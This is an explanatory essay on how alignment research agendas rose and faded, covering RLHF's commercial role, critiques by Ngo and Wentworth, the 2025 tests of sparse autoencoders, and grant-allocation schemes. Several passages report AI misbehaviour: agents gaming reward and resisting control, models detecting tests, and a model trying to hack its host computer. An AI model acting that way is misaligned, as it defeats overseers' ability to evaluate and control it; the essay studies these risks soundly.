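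ChatGPT followed later that year. It drew on InstructGPT and on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, remembers a colleague arguing that WebGPT was an alignment project because models that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the team. According to Ngo, ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

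Much the same happened at DeepMind. Irving helped to start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail but came to think that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". In its first paper, Anthropic presented its language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align.

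Once a method improves a product, the people who work on the method no longer depend on grants, because the product's budget covers their salaries and chips. Companies can change a field this way without changing anyone's mind, as happened through industrial selection among the heart-drug researchers.

In a comment on Ngo's post, the Prague researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that nobody gets credit for steps not taken, and described how his own group had turned this route down. In early 2023 the group discussed how language models had nowhere to write out their intermediate thoughts. Its members thought fixing this would be an easy way to make models more capable, so they published nothing about it and worked on theory instead. The group had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has increased since the start of 2026.

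### Whether the field rewards easy problems

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, a newcomer called Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she has got nowhere, and moves to policy work. Another newcomer, Bob, works on AI debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

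This effect could be strong. In an invented example, 100 people start on each problem, and each year 80% of the Bobs but only 40% of the Alices continue. After three years, 51 Bobs and six Alices are left, whichever problem matters more. Wentworth accepts that, under his model, the easy problems could still be the right ones.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies. In his example, an executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI consults two experts. The first says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The second's views, read generously, are compatible with racing, so the executive adopts them as company policy. Wentworth calls the executive Sam and the experts Eliezer and Paul, clear references to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

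Wentworth has also argued that the median researcher in a field determines which ideas spread there, whatever the best researchers think. In psychology, for example, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise a weak study, but the median researcher did not, and weak studies became famous. He expects alignment to have the same problem because it has recruited so many ordinary science students through effective altruist clubs. He would rather recruit people with the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and he thinks a large increase in government money would make things worse.

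One critic of this argument pointed out that France has many secure public posts in mathematics, and that French mathematicians have won about a fifth of all Fields medals. Another reader replied that anyone with the training can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. This reply is persuasive, but it also counts against Wentworth's preferred research, because a small group of brilliant theorists would have just as much trouble telling whether their theorems mattered.

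One later reviewer of Wentworth's post found its account of the field insightful. Another thought that much of what Wentworth mocked was researchers sensibly prioritising tractable problems, and said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised, shared some of his concerns but found his blanket dismissal unfair to a lot of solid work. Wentworth had declined to argue the point because, he said, answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages.

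Wentworth's model also makes it hard to separate two explanations, because Alice would leave whether the field undervalued her problem or nobody could solve it. MIRI had money, patience and staff who believed in the hard problems, so it was largely free of the pressures Wentworth describes, but its leaders still concluded that the research would not succeed in time. This suggests that theory really had stalled, though a handful of researchers at one institute is a small sample.

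### Whether alignment work mainly made AI more capable

Ngo complains that "pragmatic" alignment researchers advanced the abilities of AI systems while believing, or telling themselves, that they were making those systems safer. All three leading companies built larger language models and then trained them on human feedback, and people who cared about alignment were central to each effort. Each group could say that others would do the work if it didn't, but those others were often another group of alignment researchers.

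Ngo is particularly critical of the "overhang" argument, which some researchers used to defend rapid progress. They argued that using up the easy improvements early prevents a more sudden and dangerous jump later. Ngo says people applied the argument to whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would eventually limit progress. Other commenters defended a narrower version. They said that if a given ability arrives earlier, less computing power exists at that point, so progress from there should be slower.

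Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo considers this implausible given the InstructGPT result. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this result may be inflated because the model was trained on the judgements of the same kind of people who then assessed it. Ngo accepted that this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure, but still faulted Christiano for defending his record without discussing the result.

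*Safetywashing*, a study of safety tests, found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined, including tests of how well models met human preferences, correlated strongly with models' general ability. A company could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most substantial reply. He agreed that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable, which he thought was almost inevitable because many of a product's most visible faults are alignment faults. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the work's benefits were close to zero. He argued that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor.

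Marks also defended the decision to start with human feedback. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the arguments had helped or the model had just learned from people's ratings. He distrusts progress that only insiders can see, and thinks Ngo overrates his own ability to recognise it. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, thinks the field is going very well but admits he finds it hard to convey why.

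Neither man is a neutral judge of his own field. Marks said that, on one view, his position is like that of an engineer who improves weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make the army more effective. Ngo thought the comparison fitted, and added that such an engineer could easily lose sight of whether the work was doing good overall.

Ngo is clearly right that alignment researchers helped create the commercial chatbot. His claim that they mainly deceived themselves is weaker. He acknowledges that he cannot show the harm outweighed the benefit, since nobody knows how AI would have developed without them. He was also surprised to learn that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had praised a 2020 paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. The researchers had deliberately pushed the training too far and measured how much worse the summaries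 became. Ngo said learning this moved him a little towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet at the time.

Prestige does not explain every career. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to set up a small organisation for alignment theory, and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, joined him. Ngo replies that people tend to join a prestigious, well-paid employer and then do what their colleagues approve of. He adds that they gain less by staying after a few years, so departures do little to contradict his account.

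### What moved the field

Evidence was one reason for the move to training on human feedback. In 2016 Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, built with known methods and without any new understanding of intelligence. Ngo agrees that Christiano turned out to be right. Once it was clear that powerful AI would come from large neural networks, it made sense to experiment on them.

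But this was evidence about what kind of AI people would build. It did not show that human feedback would keep such an AI safe once it surpassed the people judging it. Ngo points out that Christiano's framing left out the possibility of using a deeper theory of intelligence to align neural networks. The success of those networks was not evidence against this idea, but the people who might have developed it had fewer and fewer places to work.

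Philanthropic money seems to have mattered less than critics suggest, since grants to MIRI grew while its influence shrank. Company money mattered much more, because companies could pay for far more people and chips for work on human feedback than donors were paying for in theory. The field could therefore shift without theorists changing their minds. The best explanation is that evidence started the shift, and the method's value to products made it much larger than the evidence justified.

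### Where the method stands in 2026

People now do less of the judging. Anthropic began to replace human ratings with ratings from an AI system that follows written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. It has also since used models to write tests and search for faults. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can grade, such as coding problems. These changes make feedback cheaper, but the model still learns to do whatever earns a high score.

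Christiano has become one of the most prominent people to warn about this. In September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that companies train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can". He argued that this could lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they had done, and that recent incidents suggested the danger was no longer just theoretical. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were personal beliefs and not the output of a precise model.

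By November he was more worried. He opened that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He had raised his estimate of the risk in the next year to about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes his concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The robot hand of 2017 had also gamed its grading, on a much smaller scale.

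Christiano also warned that models can notice when someone is testing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, a model could do well on a test because it has learned to get high scores there too.

Christiano thinks the method has some use. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for the tricks models use to earn reward. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

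### Both agendas and the four conditions

Both agendas have had few gatekeepers. For years MIRI was the main employer for agent foundations, and a researcher it rejected had little choice but to find a small grant or work unpaid. Today a few companies control the models and computing power needed for large experiments on human feedback. Theorists still depend on donors, especially Coefficient Giving.

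It is harder to tell how much hiring shaped who joined either agenda. MIRI naturally hired people who took its problems seriously, and companies hire people whose methods improve their models. No one has counted how many good theorists the companies turned away. Theory still attracts some recruits, since Ngo supervises MATS fellows while working on agent foundations.

Agent foundations has weaker tests than training on human feedback. A referee can check whether a theorem about ideal reasoners is correct, but no experiment has shown that such theorems make an AI safer. Training on human feedback gets a demanding test every day, because millions of users notice when a chatbot is unhelpful. But this is much weaker evidence about whether users could keep control of a system far more capable than they are. Outsiders may also see less of the evidence in future. Marks says he publishes less than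 he used to, partly because some of his team's work involves company secrets or makes models more valuable.

MIRI's leaders gave up their own programme rather than persist after failure, even though they could still afford to continue and no single experiment had refuted it. The researchers who carry on elsewhere are too few and too poorly funded for agent foundations to count as entrenched.

Training on human feedback comes closer to lock-in, but it hasn't clearly failed. It made models useful, and its inventors never promised it would be enough for superintelligence. Several of them have since moved to other approaches without losing their standing, and Irving now helps run an organisation that doubts the labs' methods. The companies, however, would have strong commercial reasons to keep using the method even if it failed at alignment, because their products would still depend on it.

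## Sparse autoencoders: a favoured method put to the test

No experiment has yet shown whether training on human feedback could keep a superhuman system under control, but sparse autoencoders, another method favoured by alignment researchers, have been tested in ways they could fail. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out its internal computations. The method spread quickly in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 several teams compared it with much simpler methods, which usually did better. Google DeepMind, one of the method's main developers, also cut back its research on it that year.

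### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Each neuron in a network outputs one number, its activation, for each piece of input. Interpretability researchers first tried to find out what made each neuron active, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

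The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", for example, while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". The network may confuse concepts that appear together, but this does little harm if they rarely do. Anthropic demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

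If superposition is common, nobody can understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time. Anthropic first tried redesigning the neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, reports that the new design raised the share of neurons that people could easily interpret from 35% to 60%, but may have hidden other concepts more deeply. Sparse autoencoders leave the network as it is and try to separate the patterns afterwards.

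### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network. It converts the activations at one layer of a language model into strengths for a much larger set of features, then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths alone. If *x* is the list of activations, *f* the list of strengths and *x̂* the rebuilt activations, then:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

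loss = (squared distance between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

Training adjusts the numbers in *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise the loss. The first part of the loss rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. The researcher chooses the second part's weight, λ.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features. Feature A stands for the first neuron alone, B for the second alone, and C for a pattern across both, with weights of 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The table compares four ways of describing the activations when λ is 0.1.

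| Features used | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

C gives a lower loss than A and B together because one feature replaces two. The best strength for C is slightly below the correct value of 5, a bias that several later designs tried to remove. More seriously, the network might have been representing both A and B, and the autoencoder would still have used C. A low loss therefore does not show that the network uses the autoencoder's features.

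### From one layer to millions of features

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The features looked much easier to interpret than the neurons, and Anthropic described the next obstacle as "engineering rather than science". In May 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic amplified it, the model brought the bridge into nearly every response. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* collects some of the reactions.

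OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features from GPT-4. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. The collection contains over 30 million features. Researchers also published seven new autoencoder designs between April and December 2024.

Newcomers also took up interpretability. By early 2024 it featured in about half of the presentations at MATS, and one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders came partly from a MATS fellow. Some academics who study language told Transformer that the new trainees ignored mainstream conferences and tended to "reinvent" existing methods. Academics had applied similar techniques to language models by 2021. The demand for supervisors still drew some of these academics in. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave the reasons in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders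 need grant recipients."

Insiders already knew of problems with sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's version usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. An OpenAI researcher and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed, though Nanda still guessed that autoencoders would be useful.

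### Hendrycks's charge

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known accusation that support for interpretability owed more to influence than to evidence. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that support for the field should depend on its track record instead of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". A month earlier, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling for more interpretability research. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

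Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole aim is probably unrealistic. The numbers that make up a modern model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph without losing the rare cases where it is dangerous. They also list earlier techniques that excited people and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, for example, were supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision, but they barely changed when researchers scrambled some of the network's layers.

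Anthropic did promote the method, and its leaders have close personal ties to Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. But Hendrycks and Hiscott give no figures for grants, and the charge cannot explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic and do not need grants, put so much into the same method. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that mathematically minded people are drawn to complete, tidy accounts, which might have made the method popular without any help from funders. Hendrycks has his own rival approach, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses those patterns to change a model's behaviour.

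### The tests of 2025

Until then, researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features, which the loss function already rewards. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a practical task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained classifiers called probes to read facts from a model's activations, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. The linear probe used a weighted sum of all the activations, while the autoencoder probe used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two kinds of example.

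Kantamneni and colleagues expected the autoencoder probe to do better in four conditions: when data were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, when some labels were wrong, and when the test examples differed from the training examples. They reasoned that a probe relying on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They collected 113 datasets. In the first two conditions, they tested whether adding the autoencoder probe to five ordinary methods improved results. In the other two, they compared it directly with a linear probe. On average, the autoencoder probe did not help in any of the four conditions.

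One feature shows how a probe could fail by detecting particular English words rather than the idea they express. The feature ranked an English sentence containing the phrase "living room" above one without it 99% of the time. After the researchers translated the sentences into French, the figure fell to 64%, when guessing would give 50%.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, autoencoder probes had slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That experiment used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the value at the last position. When they copied Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole text, and the share dropped to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had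 "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results had repeatedly vanished like this.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, a task with an obvious use in safety. Some of the 4,046 training prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. To see whether the probes would still work on unfamiliar examples, the researchers tested them on another 3,850 prompts, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests that looked harmful.

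The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature was enough. A combination of about 20 did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

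In March 2025 the team announced that it would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and guessed that the field had over-invested in them. It stressed that other results had contributed to the decision. On AxBench, a Stanford University benchmark that tests ways of steering models towards chosen concepts, asking for the concept in the prompt had worked best, and autoencoders had done worse than several simpler ways of changing a model's activations. They had also done poorly at making a model forget dangerous biology knowledge.

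Another result cast doubt on the features themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the experiment it cites, features from random and trained networks got similar scores on common measures of interpretability. Features from a random network may capture structure in the text itself, and some features of trained networks clearly reflect learning, so the result doesn't mean that every feature is an illusion. But a good average score isn't enough to establish whether features reflect learning or only the structure of the text.

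*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more direct test, on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of the four designs they tried found only 7% to 9% of the true features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Feature C in the example above illustrates the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

### What the defenders kept

Marks, of Anthropic, thought the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that found every concept in a model perfectly might not produce much better probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers handle unfamiliar examples better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. Linear probes can classify prompts without explaining anything, so he thought their success counted more against interpretability in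 general than against autoencoders in particular. But he conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should be disappointed.

Nanda replied that his change of mind did not rest on one experiment. If the method were as good as people had hoped, he said, it should not have been so hard to find uses for it. His argument seems stronger than Marks's objection, which explains why an autoencoder might only match a linear probe, but not why it would lose information the probe could use.

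Autoencoders may still be good at finding things nobody was looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that most of the failures came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, and most of the successes from searches for unknown concepts. The Google DeepMind team had used autoencoder features to discover that its harmless prompts were formatted differently from its harmful ones, which could have let a probe separate them by formatting alone. Researchers have also used autoencoders or closely related methods to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and signs that a model plans ahead.

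Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic used the method on Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When Anthropic suppressed the features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because they had helped to restrain it. The features helped to explain the behaviour, but someone who relied only on their labels would have suppressed them and made the model more dangerous.

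These uses are narrower than the original hope, and simpler methods may work as well for some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also reveal bad labels and accidental patterns in datasets.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind went further and, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations, and had learned little about whether they would ever make models understandable. It now wanted every project to show results on a practical task, and recommended checking for signs of progress after about two weeks.

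Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate of 0% on tests of bad behaviour, partly because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference between the activations that two contrasting prompts produced while the model ran, the failure rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this very simple technique, despite years of work on them.

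Under the new policy, an idea that needs three years of development will look like a failure after two weeks. If everyone followed the same rule, the field could abandon a good method after a run of bad luck, as the researchers in Zollman's model did. The team acknowledged that its members disagreed about this, and it wanted some researchers to continue ambitious work. Google DeepMind also continued to supply the tools, releasing a second Gemma Scope later that month.

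### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then challenged the belief that had made sparse autoencoders seem necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that tracing a model's computations required no more ordinary neurons than autoencoder features. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu had also led the work on AxBench.

The most surprising challenge came in October 2026 from Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for superposition in 2019, a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that the researchers misread the circuit, because no later part of the network puts the car signal back together. It was also the only such circuit they had,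 and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

Cammarata retrained the same kind of network with a modernized design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version at least 99% were. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable.

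Some of this difference must come from better tools and newer models, but some depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" later in training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one idea branching out, though another rater might count three. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% too literally.

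*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives firmer numbers. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activated it from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test because the comparison text is random, and the researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

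Anthropic, the company most closely associated with sparse autoencoders, published supporting evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for two subjects that seem unrelated, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

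Neurons have not outperformed other methods in every comparison either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Linear probes had outperformed autoencoders at much the same task. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the Goodfire figures on how few neurons matter came from a single model. In tests of 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation may still be too large for a person to follow.

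### Lock-in or self-correction

Several conditions favoured lock-in. Three companies dominated the method's development, fellowships trained newcomers in it, and for more than a year its supporters used a measure of success that could not show whether the features were real. But after the method failed, Google DeepMind cut back its work on it, about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The amyloid theory, by contrast, has led its field for more than three decades. The researchers who reported the failure did not suffer for it. Nanda still leads his team, and LessWrong's moderators singled out the March 2025 post for praise because it reported negative results.

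Google DeepMind had made its models and autoencoders freely available, so students could run serious tests without working at a frontier lab. The researchers' standing also seems to have mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had found no practical benefit from autoencoders. One of them, from 2024, had already reported that neurons were better at separating facts about geography, but the field took little notice until Nanda's team spoke up. Nanda had also supervised Kantamneni and Engels at MATS. The first evidence against superposition to attract wide attention therefore came from someone who had helped to establish the idea, and an outsider with the same results might not have changed as many minds.

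Shared authors also make the 2025 tests somewhat less independent than they look. The two studies of probing had 11 authors in total, and two of them, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, worked on both. That is an overlap of 18% (2/11) by Danchev and colleagues' measure. But AxBench and the experiment on random networks came from other groups, so the case against the method does not depend on one circle of colleagues.

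The field gave up sparse autoencoders more quickly than the assumptions behind them. Researchers spent about six years building a large research programme on superposition, and if Cammarata is right, the best-known example of it in a real network was a mistake. That comes closer to lock-in, although the toy networks show that superposition can happen, and nobody yet knows how common it is in large models. Researchers have also stayed in interpretability. Those at Google DeepMind moved to other questions about models' internals and behaviour, though Marks had pointed out that some of the results counted against interpretability itself.

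## Ways of spreading decisions about grants and jobs

The retreat from sparse autoencoders depended partly on luck, because a respected team happened to test its own method and publish the negative results. Structural checks are rules or institutions that make lock-in less likely whatever the people involved believe. Some change who chooses grantees and staff, or limit how much those people decide. Public research agencies have the best evidence on these checks because they keep records of rejected applicants as well as funded ones. Alignment funders have built more unusual schemes but have hardly measured their effects.

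### How well reviewers choose

Review panels are worst at judging proposals close to the line between acceptance and rejection. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which better review scores were associated with more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this held mainly for the top 2% of scores. Across the top 20%, using the scores to pick the more successful of two grants worked only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The NIH's funding cut-off usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%.

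These near-arbitrary decisions have lasting effects. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who narrowly won early-career grants in a Dutch competition with those who narrowly lost. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that winners had more resources for further applications and some losers stopped competing.

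The extra money does not mean that the panels had found the better researchers. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of British grants later had more research income but, across the whole sample, no other advantage in academic output. Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who lost. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared junior NIH applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. The losers were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who stayed outperformed the winners. A panel's slight preference for one agenda near the cut-off could therefore make a large difference to who remains in the field.

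Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) suggests that an obvious remedy, keeping people from judging work close to their own, could make funding decisions worse. Li compared NIH applicants cited by permanent panel members with applicants cited only by temporary members, who have less influence. Reviewers favoured work related to their own, but they were also better at judging its quality. On balance, their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them.

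Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias when they assigned medical research proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals near their own field and to highly novel ones. The results may differ from Li's because her reviewers met as a committee, where an insider could argue for a proposal, while Boudreau's scored alone and may have noticed more flaws in subjects they knew well. The penalty for novelty is more worrying for a field at risk of lock-in, because replacing insiders with outsiders might not remove it.

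### Lotteries, anonymous proposals and longer grants

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among those the reviewers cannot rank. Suppose a funder can pay for 15 of 100 proposals. Its panel agrees on the best two but cannot rank the next 18, of which nine follow the field's favoured agenda and nine follow a rival. If the panel breaks ties in favour of the work it knows, the favoured agenda gets nine of the remaining 13 grants and the rival gets four. If the funder draws lots instead, each agenda gets 6.5 of those grants on average.

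The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its small research grants since 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses one only for proposals near the funding line that its panels cannot separate. The British Academy reported that its awards reached a wider range of people and universities, which is evidence that the lottery changed who got money, but not that it improved the research. A lottery also cannot help an idea that reviewers reject before the draw.

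AI safety had a good opportunity to try this in 2026, when grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money, about $30,000 each on average, according to Manifund. If it had drawn lots among the endorsed applications, it could have compared the winners with similar people who lost only by chance. This would be more reliable than the Dutch comparison, because even applicants on either side of a cut-off differ a little.

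Anonymous review limits the advantage of an applicant's reputation. The US National Science Foundation found that removing names from proposals on evolution and climate change produced strikingly different rankings. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that in a small field, reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal, and that anonymity hides useful evidence about whether an applicant can carry out the plan. They lean towards giving the proposal more weight without ignoring the applicant. The Australian Research Council, for example, weights the proposal at 70% and the researcher at 30%.

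Funders can also give researchers more time before judging them. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first renewal. Its investigators produced far more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary NIH grants, but also more flops, papers cited less than anything they had written before. The institute's careful selection of investigators may explain part of the difference, but if longer grants encourage risk, one would expect more successes and more flops.

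The closest equivalent in AI safety may be the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which funds people at any career stage instead of set projects. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. The fund brings in a donor from outside the usual circle, but it is too new to have results.

### Hiring rules

German universities traditionally do not appoint their own staff to professorships, and state laws restrict such appointments, with exceptions. A researcher who wants a chair normally has to persuade a department that did not train or employ them. This makes it harder for a professor to install a loyal successor.

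A rule against universities hiring their own graduates mainly burdens researchers, who may have to move their families or leave academia even when the best post for them is at their own university. The rule is also a weak protection against shared ideas. If every department teaches the same approach, moving graduates between departments doesn't make the field less uniform.

An equivalent in alignment would stop Anthropic from hiring its own fellows straight away. Anthropic would lose people it had just trained, and many would presumably go to organisations whose researchers teach in the same fellowships. Having someone from outside the mentor's circle assess each fellow's work before a lab makes an offer would be more useful.

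### The S-process

The most ambitious attempt to spread decisions in AI safety is the S-process, short for "simulation process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to advise its funders.

1. Part-time evaluators called recommenders estimate how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more.
2. Each funder makes the same kind of estimate for the recommenders, which determines how much money each one directs.
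3. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to give small sums, usually described as $1,000 at a time, to whichever applicant they think would benefit most from the next dollar.
4. The recommenders debate their differences and revise their estimates, and the funders make the final decision.

Suppose an engineer and a theorist each have $150,000 to give away in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much each of them values the first, second and third $50,000 that a project receives, regardless of who gives it.

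| Project | Engineer's values | Theorist's values |
|---|---|---|
| Testing tool | 10, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Theory project | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 2 |
| Training course | 6, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

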